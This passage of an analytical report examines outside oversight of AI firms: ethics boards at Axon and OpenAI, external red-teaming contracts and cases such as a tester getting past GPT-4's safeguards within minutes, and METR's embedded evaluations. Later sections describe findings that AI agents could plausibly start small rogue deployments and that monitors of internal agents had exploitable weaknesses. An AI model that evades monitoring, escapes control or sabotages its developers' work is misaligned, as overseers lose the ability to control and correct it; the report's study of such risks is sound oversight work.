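The board first criticised the announcement publicly. On 6 June nine members resigned, saying they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) gives the board's total membership as 13. On the day of the resignations, Smith said the company was pausing the project, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He said he had only meant to start a conversation, and called it unfortunate that the members had left before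 Axon could address their technical questions.

Axon remained interested in the idea after the pause. In April 2023 it again described robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and military use. That September it told The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone in its research programme but had nothing for sale. In October 2025 Axon's president again talked about stationing Taser drones on school roofs, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing* (2025).

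Axon also replaced the board with a weaker one. Its Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, announced in September 2022, advises on a limited number of products each year and is led by an Axon executive. When The Markup looked a year later, the company's website had no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles. The old board's reports were also gone from the site, although the Policing Project still publishes them.

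### OpenAI's council on well-being

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI made up of eight specialists in subjects such as psychology, psychiatry and children's use of technology. By June 2026 the announcement page listed six, without explaining the difference. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI said the council would advise it and ask questions, and added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It did not mention any right for the council to publish.

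Hours later Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, which surprised OpenAI's staff. When the company briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the feature. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

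OpenAI has not launched the feature so far. In early March it postponed the launch, which it had planned for the first quarter, but insisted that the feature was still coming. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company wants to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. OpenAI has not ruled the feature out.

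The council was only one of several obstacles. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, an error rate that could have let in about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. Engineers were also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking depictions of child abuse and non-consensual sex. OpenAI said in early March that it wanted to focus on other products first. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that staff and investors had raised concerns about the effect on society.

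The council's advice was apparently not enough on its own, since OpenAI heard it in January and kept to its plan. The advice may have had more influence after someone told a newspaper about the private meeting. The vote seems to have become public after OpenAI postponed the feature but before it decided to shelve it, when staff and investors could cite the vote in support of their own objections.

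OpenAI credits the council with some effect on less contentious work. It says individual experts, several of whom later joined the council, helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in late February, also mentions the council's help with a feature that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if they may need support. The post discusses lawsuits over ChatGPT's effect on users' mental health, but it does not mention that the council had unanimously opposed another planned product the month before because its members thought it was dangerous.

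### Committees that can say no

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also began as an advisory body. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its members (OpenAI, 2024). It now has final authority over the release of new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

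Paul Christiano, who had publicly criticised the industry, joined the committee in September 2026. Until 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He has warned that companies including OpenAI are not on course to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low.

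Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he has a seat on the nonprofit's board and on the safety committee, but attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

Unlike the well-being council, the committee to which Christiano was appointed makes decisions that bind the company. It would probably also be harder for OpenAI to abolish, because the company made commitments about its governance to the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it restructured in October 2025. The appointment also brings OpenAI legitimacy. The foundation's announcement calls Christiano an "independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, which makes his record of criticism one of his qualifications.

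Christiano remains an adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he will now stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models. The government therefore loses some of his help with testing models from both OpenAI and its rivals.

The clearest evidence of the committee's influence would be a release that it delayed when managers wanted to proceed. The foundation's announcement gives no example. The committee may still have influence, because managers who expect a refusal may fix a problem before they ask for approval. For now, outsiders have to judge the committee by the powers it has, because they can't see how it uses them.

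### Which design choices mattered?

A company that sets up an ethics board has to decide on the board's responsibilities, legal form, members, decision-making process and resources. Each of these choices could affect whether the board changes anything. Four cases are too few to separate their effects, but they are evidence against some common assumptions.

Axon's board stressed that companies should consult advisers before they design a product, because changes become expensive later. The board's own record fits that advice, since Axon had no facial recognition product to give up when the board considered the technology. OpenAI, by contrast, briefed its council on adult mode three months after Altman had announced it, when accepting the council's advice meant backing down publicly.

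All four boards consisted of outsiders, but none appears to have been a separate legal entity, so Google and DeepMind could simply end theirs. Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are stronger models. The Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram, works through a separate company, and a trust that Meta funded years in advance pays for it. Anthropic's trust owns a special class of shares that allows it to elect a majority of the company's directors. A right attached to shares is usually easier to enforce than a promise in a contract, because a company that breaks a contract can often just pay damages. But Anthropic's trustees do not review each product, so their power over any one release is indirect.

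The choice of members can matter a great deal, as Google found when a single appointment to its council set off the petition. Letting a board choose its own successors, as Axon increasingly did, protects it from a company that wants friendlier advisers. But it does not fix a poor initial selection, and it may produce a board of like-minded people. DeepMind's panel had distinguished members but no specialist in the subject that most worried the public.

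Neither the voting rules nor the size of the majority made much difference. OpenAI's council was unanimous and Axon's board split two to one, and both companies initially planned to carry on anyway.

Payment also mattered less than one might expect. If every member of Axon's board had accepted full payment in 2019, the total would have been $165,000 a year, while DeepMind's reviewers were unpaid. A paid board is easier to dismiss as bought, but Axon's board was the one that resigned. It also has the stronger claim to have changed a product, although DeepMind's panel had the most freedom to speak and to hire its own experts.

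The right to publish had a clearer effect. Readers could compare the boards' published criticisms of DeepMind Health and Axon with what the companies did next, whereas they know about the vote on adult mode only because of a leak. A right to publish makes it much harder for a company to use advisers' names while keeping quiet about their objections, though the company can still ignore their advice.

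### Did resignation achieve more than advice?

Social scientists call resignation "exit" and arguing from within "voice". At Axon, exit appears to have worked faster. Neither the board's vote nor its pleas before the announcement stopped the drone project, but Axon paused it on the day nine members left.

The resignations probably carried such weight because the members who left had worked with Axon for up to four years, had seen its plans and had publicly credited it with good decisions. The public could therefore see their departure as closer to an ally's objection than a habitual opponent's, which made it more damaging. It also mattered that they left together and explained why. When Acquisti declined his seat on Google's council, he gave only a brief reason, and Google kept the council until thousands of employees demanded changes to it.

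The pause, however, was a small concession that ended several days of terrible publicity. Friedman said at the time that even on Axon's most optimistic schedule, the company would not have had a drone for a couple of years. The resignations also may not have been decisive, because they came on top of the board's public rebuke and widespread criticism of the plan.

The members could use resignation as leverage only once. After they left, they published a detailed report on the drones in January 2023, but they no longer saw Axon's plans in advance or met with its chief executive. The public also lost a source of information. By the time Axon returned to facial recognition, its official advisers were a council led by one of its own executives, and Friedman was commenting as an outsider.

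Advice on facial recognition brought a longer-lasting change, a public commitment that held for about six years. The request was also easier to grant, since Smith already had doubts and Axon had no product to withdraw. Advice seems to have a better chance while a company is undecided, and resignation can force a delay once the company has made up its mind, provided that it cares what the public thinks of the people leaving. Neither would have saved DeepMind's panel, because the company no longer wanted its advisers and had no reason to fear losing them.

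A member's formal power also affects what they lose by resigning. Someone who leaves OpenAI's well-being council gives up regular meetings and the chance to be heard early. Christiano would give up a vote on whether OpenAI may release its next model, and his replacement might be less inclined to use it. He therefore has more reason to stay through a disagreement, and his departure would be a more serious warning.

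## Can invited red-teamers say what they find?

An adviser who disagrees with a company can resign and explain why. That is less of an option for outside red-teamers, who try to make a model fail, because their projects typically last only a few hours or weeks. They work under a confidentiality agreement, but they have first-hand evidence from using a product that most advisers only hear about. Whether they can share that evidence depends largely on when they speak and which version of the model they tested.

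### How an engagement works

OpenAI has invited outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs these projects. OpenAI's staff usually choose the first topics, because they have seen early test results and have expectations about what the model can do. They then look for testers with the right expertise. For GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, OpenAI prioritized subjects such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. Testers can add topics once they start.

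OpenAI also decides which version of the model the testers use, and each choice has a drawback.

| What testers use | What they can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An early model without safeguards | What the model can do before OpenAI restrains it | It behaves differently from the finished product |
| An early model with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests | It still behaves differently from the finished product |
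| A model with most safeguards in place | Whether the protections around the model work | It may lack the monitoring that OpenAI adds at launch |
| The released product | How the whole system works in real use | The public is already using it |

Testers write up each finding in a set format, usually with the exchange that produced it and a severity rating. OpenAI's staff then decide whether the model broke an existing rule, whether the company needs a new one, and what to fix. OpenAI describes some of the testing in a system card, the safety report it releases with a new model, and chooses how much detail to include.

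Ahmad and colleagues give practical reasons for using outsiders, who may know more than OpenAI's staff about subjects such as medicine or a region's politics. They also list "enhancing public trust and the legitimacy of AI risk assessments" among the benefits, and say that independent testers reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Outsiders probably do reduce the conflict of interest in finding faults, but they do less about the conflict in deciding which faults to fix or publish, because OpenAI still makes those decisions. Ahmad and colleagues partly concede this when they say that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold developers accountable for the risks it uncovers.

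Testers may also run short of time. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. METR published its results with a warning that it had done the work in a relatively short time, with only simple software for letting the model act, and that more effort might well have revealed stronger performance. A rushed test can therefore make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. Some developers have since given METR longer access.

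### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. These excerpts are the best public evidence of what OpenAI asks of outsiders who see a model early. OpenAI treats these assessments, which include measuring what a model can do, as separate from red-teaming, so red-teamers may sign different terms.

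Under the terms in one excerpt, assessors may use their work in research papers only if OpenAI first approves the text in writing. Model outputs also stay confidential if OpenAI has not released the version that produced them by the time of publication. Many early versions are never released, so an assessor who found a serious fault in one might need permission to describe it even after the finished model was on sale.

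Another excerpt is looser, letting researchers publish non-commercial work on a publicly available version without approval and ending most of their duty of confidentiality after two years. A third excerpt defines confidential information so broadly that it includes the contract's own terms. An assessor bound by it could not freely tell readers what the contract had stopped them from saying.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Both are reasonable aims, since a detailed account of an unfixed fault could help people exploit it. But the published clause does not limit OpenAI's right of approval to those purposes. The company has approved substantial reports, including METR's on GPT-5, and if it reviewed the o3 report in the same way, it approved an unflattering remark. OpenAI also offers to pay all its assessors and says payment never depends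 on the results.

### Which faults did OpenAI fix?

Ahmad and colleagues describe several fixes OpenAI made because of red-teaming. Before DALL-E 2's release, testers found requests that got past its defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI added safeguards and built a test to detect when the model stopped using its assigned voice. It also turned requests written by DALL-E 3's testers into automated tests, which it can run cheaply on later models.

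OpenAI's staff might have found the same faults without help. They seem less likely to have found the imitated voices, because the outsiders brought a wide range of voices and accents that a small team might have lacked.

The fullest independent account of a red team's work is *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia 2023), a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen of GPT-4's 50 testers. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, used the model to suggest a new nerve agent. OpenAI used the testers' findings to retrain GPT-4 before releasing it. Lauren Kahn, who studies military uses of AI, and other security testers noticed the model's answers becoming considerably safer during testing.

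Many of the testers told Murgia that OpenAI had been rigorous, but some described remaining faults. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, found stereotypes about marginalised communities even in later versions, and more invented facts in Farsi than in English. The testers spoke on the record a month after the release, so invited testers can sometimes criticise a product openly once it is public.

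Testers often cannot tell whether a finding led to a fix. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025), a study from the research institute Data & Society, draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public red-teaming events. It found that organisations rarely told hired consultants what had been done about the problems. One consultant knew only that the developers might use the group's prompts to update their safety filters.

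Some of the difficulty is technical. Practitioners told Singh and colleagues that a fault in a model rarely has the kind of definitive patch that an ordinary software bug might have. A company may change the filters around the model, train the model further or wait for the next version. One alarming answer is also too little evidence to base a policy on, so staff first look for similar cases and measure how common they are. "Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe," one practitioner said. Even so, a company could tell its testers which of these steps it has taken.

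OpenAI did something similar for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. It asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating how dangerous the models could become if a malicious user retrained them. OpenAI changed the method in response, published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The assessors reviewed a method instead of attacking a model, but a similar list published after red-teaming would show red-teamers and the public what the exercise had changed.

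### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

Nathan Labenz co-founded Waymark, a company that used OpenAI's models to make video advertisements. He got early access to GPT-4 as a customer in August 2022 and then asked to join the red team. He kept the story to himself until November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and people were trying to work out why. He told it in an essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, and at greater length in a podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

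Labenz says he worked 80 hours a week for two months without pay. Murgia reports that GPT-4's testers each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and that most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. That would mean Labenz put in about as much time as 16 of the busiest testers combined. He remembers a smaller team than Murgia describes, about 30 people, of whom only half were active and few knew how to get the best out of a language model.

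The first version he tested would attempt any request, however harmful. OpenAI later gave him a version it expected to refuse such requests, but he got past its safeguards within minutes. He didn't think GPT-4 was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and he supported its release, but he worried about the model that would come after it. When he asked what conditions GPT-4 had to meet before its launch, OpenAI's staff said they could not tell him. He warned them that he might have to take his concerns to someone more senior, and by his account they neither approved nor forbade it.

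Labenz consulted a few friends in AI safety, who suggested he speak to a member of OpenAI's board. The member he met had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Another red-teamer told OpenAI about Labenz's conversations, and the company removed Labenz from the project for talking to people outside it. The board member then wrote that she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and that she would pursue the matter internally.

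The only public account of OpenAI's reasons comes from Labenz. The company had some grounds for objecting, because he had described an unreleased product to people outside it. Labenz believes the tester who reported him feared that news of such a capable model would speed up the race between developers. But Labenz had also tried to raise a safety concern with the people responsible for overseeing the company, and OpenAI had apparently given its testers no approved way to do so.

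His opinion of the company later improved. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model than GPT-4 and much better safeguards than he had seen. When he advised the company to tell future testers more about its plans, staff replied that they had learned from the first round and would do some things differently. By the time he published his story, he thought OpenAI had struck "an impressive balance" between spreading the technology and investing in safety.

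One fault Labenz had reported lasted about a year. GPT-4 would help with a type of online fraud even when the user made the criminal purpose obvious. He tried the same request on each new version and reported the result, and OpenAI thanked him each time. A version released in November 2023 refused the request but still complied when he worded it more subtly.

Labenz admits he kept quiet about this fault partly because he didn't want to give criminals ideas and partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website. A tester with a business to protect may therefore hold back criticism that no contract forbids. Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access can also give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

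### The Sora protest

On 26 November 2024, artists who were testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, gave the public access to it without permission. Fortune (2024) reported that they were protesting what they called exploitation. In their open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords* (Elwes, Akten and colleagues), they said OpenAI had promised they would be "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". They had come to believe that their real job was to tell the world that Sora was useful to artists, which they called "art washing".

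The letter said about 300 artists were in the programme. It complained that they were doing unpaid work for a company valued at $150 billion, and that only a few, chosen through a competition, would have their films screened. OpenAI also had to approve every video before the artists could share it.

OpenAI shut down early access for all the artists after three hours, and by the next morning Quartz had counted more than 630 signatures on the letter. An OpenAI spokesperson told Gizmodo that participation was voluntary and that hundreds of artists had helped the company decide which features and safeguards to develop first. OpenAI also promised continued support through grants and events, according to Quartz. The artists may well have both improved Sora and provided publicity, but in its statement OpenAI did not name any feature or safeguard that they had changed.

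The approval rule matters most to people judging Sora by the artists' work, because if OpenAI can hold back disappointing or embarrassing videos, the published ones are weak evidence of what the tool usually produces. One critic's endorsement likewise means less if nine others declined to give one. The choice of artists had a similar effect, since Elwes and colleagues were not opposed to AI as an artistic tool and remarked that OpenAI probably wouldn't have invited them if they had been. A later website about the protest, *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, describes a debate over whether artists can shape AI or are "simply suppliers of data and credibility".

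OpenAI had already used red-teaming to promote Sora, featuring it prominently on the page that announced the tool in February 2024, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*. Their essay, written at Microsoft's research division, compares red-teamers with content moderators, who remove disturbing material from social media. Red-teamers may have to imagine how an abuser thinks and then read what the model produces. Companies sometimes compensate outside experts with prestige or free use of a model. Confidentiality agreements have stopped content moderators from speaking about their working conditions. The essay builds on related research but is not a study of red-teamers, so it does not show how common these problems are.

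The protest brought the artists' complaints to a wide audience, but everyone with early access lost it. The protest does not seem to have delayed the product much, as OpenAI released Sora to paying customers about two weeks later.

### The DEF CON exercise

Public red-teaming lets outsiders see a model's failures without relying on the developer's account. The best-known exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, with White House support. About 2,200 people had 17,000 conversations with AI models, according to Computing's *The social engineering of the self*. The models came from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Participants competed to produce 21 kinds of failure, such as false statements and biased answers.

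One early finding was that people often mislead chatbots by accident. Rumman Chowdhury, whose nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped organise the event, gave the example of someone who tells a chatbot they doubt a vaccine, then asks about an alternative remedy. Because developers train chatbots to be agreeable, the answer may support what the person already believes. Chowdhury said deliberate attacks and unintended harm were harder to tell apart than she had expected. Private red teams may miss such faults if they concentrate on malicious users. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

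The organisers were still processing the results that autumn and published a report and a set of the harmful conversations in 2024. By then the developers had newer models. The data became the basis for a programme that rewarded people for finding bias in AI systems. No developer appears to have publicly credited the exercise with a particular fix, though some may have used the findings privately.

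Singh and colleagues conclude that such events also help educate the public. One cybersecurity practitioner hoped that people who had made a model say whatever they wanted would think, "maybe I shouldn't trust it". A developer that takes part may look more open even as participants learn to trust its product less. But the participants could only test existing models and had no say in what the companies built.

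### Testing without an invitation

People who test a released model on their own initiative don't need the developer's approval to publish, but Singh and colleagues warn that these testers may lose their accounts or face lawsuits. Testing can violate a company's terms of service, and American law does not specifically protect researchers who test in good faith.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, if they test models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing faults responsibly. Developers would let universities or other independent bodies help decide who qualified. Several developers already offered legal protection to people who reported conventional security holes, but that protection often didn't cover research into harmful or biased answers.

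OpenAI adopted part of the idea. After seeing an early draft, it extended its existing legal protection to research on its models' vulnerabilities and to academic research on their safety, though it left the exact limits unclear. The researchers who secured this change campaigned from outside the company. OpenAI's promise cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing a case, so testers would be safer if the law protected them.

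Singh and colleagues suggest handling faults that are dangerous to publish at once the way computer security researchers do, by warning the company and giving it time to fix the problem before going public. This delays publication, but the researcher still decides whether to publish, whereas OpenAI's approval clause lets the company decide.

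## What do evaluators gain and give up by working inside a company?

Red-teamers who spend a few hours or weeks with a model can find faults in it, but they learn little about how its developer trains models, monitors them or uses them in its own research. Evaluators who work inside the company can see some of this, but in return they accept limits on what they can tell the public. The fullest record is that of METR, the nonprofit that had little time with OpenAI's o3 in 2025. By late 2026 its staff had worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

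Before it had this kind of access, METR worried that its name would give people false assurance. In an online discussion about outside evaluation, it said it did not want to "accidentally safety-wash". Some people had assumed that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would tell the public if anything concerning happened, but its early tests had been confidential and it had lacked the access to do them properly. METR also didn't want companies to use a shortage of capable evaluators as an excuse. It thought their reluctance to share information was a bigger obstacle than its own small size. It suggested that a METR employee could observe a developer's work from inside, which would take less effort than a full evaluation.

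### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out before they answer. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

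None of the four companies could veto the report. This was an improvement for METR, which had previously needed companies to approve some of its reports. METR sent the four companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies had other ways to control what the public learned. Each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting details that supported METR's main claims were removed without a note. A company could also leave the project without a public announcement at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.

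The right to leave silently could make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join such a project, three of them have a serious weakness, and two of those three leave when they see that the assessment is likely to expose it. The published report would cover eight companies, only one of which has a serious weakness, and readers would not know that any had left. Granting this right may still have been worthwhile, because some companies might not have joined without it.

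METR openly described how its need for good working relationships had affected the report. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

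METR nevertheless stood by its conclusions. It said that the claims it left out would not have changed them, and that it would have told readers about any redaction that mattered. It also thought the project was an excellent step towards assessments that others could repeat, but wanted future assessments to set clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

The only claims METR mentioned leaving out were unflattering. A careful editor might cut a weak and marginal criticism from any report, but an evaluator that cuts doubtful criticism while keeping doubtful praise can produce a report that is too kind, even if it can defend every cut. Readers can't tell whether this happened, and they know to consider the possibility only because METR disclosed the omissions.

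One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring, when a company could withdraw without anyone knowing. It became less true of Anthropic in the autumn, after its chief executive publicly promised to let evaluators in.

### METR at Anthropic

METR began reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models in October 2025, when it agreed that the risk of the models sabotaging the company's work was low. Its later reviews were more critical. In May 2026 it examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and imprecise questions. It also thought Anthropic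 had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei named METR as an example, compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and said Anthropic would adopt the arrangement without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman said he supported the idea too, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

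In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. Six METR employees got company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up any veto over their reports but could require narrow redactions. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. The evaluators would see what was withheld on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

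The company had also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, so it already faced some political pressure to do so.

METR's most important work at Anthropic that year began before Amodei's essay. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

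Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, the units of text by which developers measure and bill model use. METR used them mostly to analyse data. METR also disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Under the publication terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which went beyond the narrow redactions it described in October. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any finding depended significantly on it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

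### A different account of Anthropic's progress

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators.

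The public statement was therefore defensible, but it gave readers a poor idea of how close Anthropic thought it might be to doubling its pace. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Nobody could have made that comparison from Anthropic's published documents alone.

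METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But unlike Anthropic, METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for risks from automated research and development (R&D).

METR published both documents on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, the kind a computer can grade. METR's team was not unanimous, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

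Part of the evidence is a score that combines many tests of AI models. On Anthropic's version of this score, its models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed other assumptions, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

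METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR called its guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The company may not speed up as much as its staff do, because someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a model to finish training.

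Through its inside access, METR got the data for these estimates and heard the staff's conflicting explanations. It could also look at models before the public knew about them. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models and the dates when most of its employees got access to them. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor before anyone outside the company has used it.

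### The redactions and the British Parliament

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said some of them were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

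The right to disclose redactions was valuable here because it let readers know that the published evidence was the weaker part. Without that right, METR could have published the same estimate with the same gaps, and readers might have assumed that the test scores were its main evidence.

Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, had argued against this kind of reliance six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could simply verify. Readers can rely on a financial auditor's verdict without seeing the accounts in detail, because they know roughly which rules the auditor applied. AI evaluators have no such rules yet, so readers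 learn less from an unexplained verdict, and other researchers can't use the evidence behind it to develop better standards.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. The concern about speed is serious if, as Amodei says, the industry is already moving too fast. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Either motive would lead the company to redact the same material, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

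METR might be able to help assess Anthropic's redactions, because it has seen what was removed. An evaluator with that access could judge whether each redaction fits the company's stated reason and publish the result without revealing the redacted material. In November, METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. For an updated version of its review of the February risk report, it did not examine whether Anthropic had been right to leave out non-public evidence. METR also noted in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

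On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report and the basis for the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She said the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information because that information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers.

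White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Parliamentary committees can take evidence in private, which might have addressed the concern about competitors, but the letter did not discuss that option.

The committee, like other readers, could therefore decide whether to accept METR's judgment but could not inspect the evidence. An evaluator that agrees to see a company's secrets on the public's behalf can make it easier for the company to refuse to show them to elected representatives. Anthropic might have refused anyway, and without METR the committee might not have known what to ask for.

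### Secrecy inside METR

METR's promises of confidentiality also limit what its own staff can tell one another. METR uses six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company is developing it, and they discuss it by codename. This makes leaks less likely and gives companies a reason to share more, but it leaves fewer colleagues able to challenge a mistaken conclusion.

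In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that watch its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher found several weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. METR (2026) judged that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitoring. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, but only some of METR's staff received a copy, and it was redacted.

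Keeping such a report private makes sense because it could teach people, or AI systems, how to avoid detection. The public got a short description instead. METR did something similar at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring of its internal agents. They also found new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

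### OpenAI's assessors and Accenture

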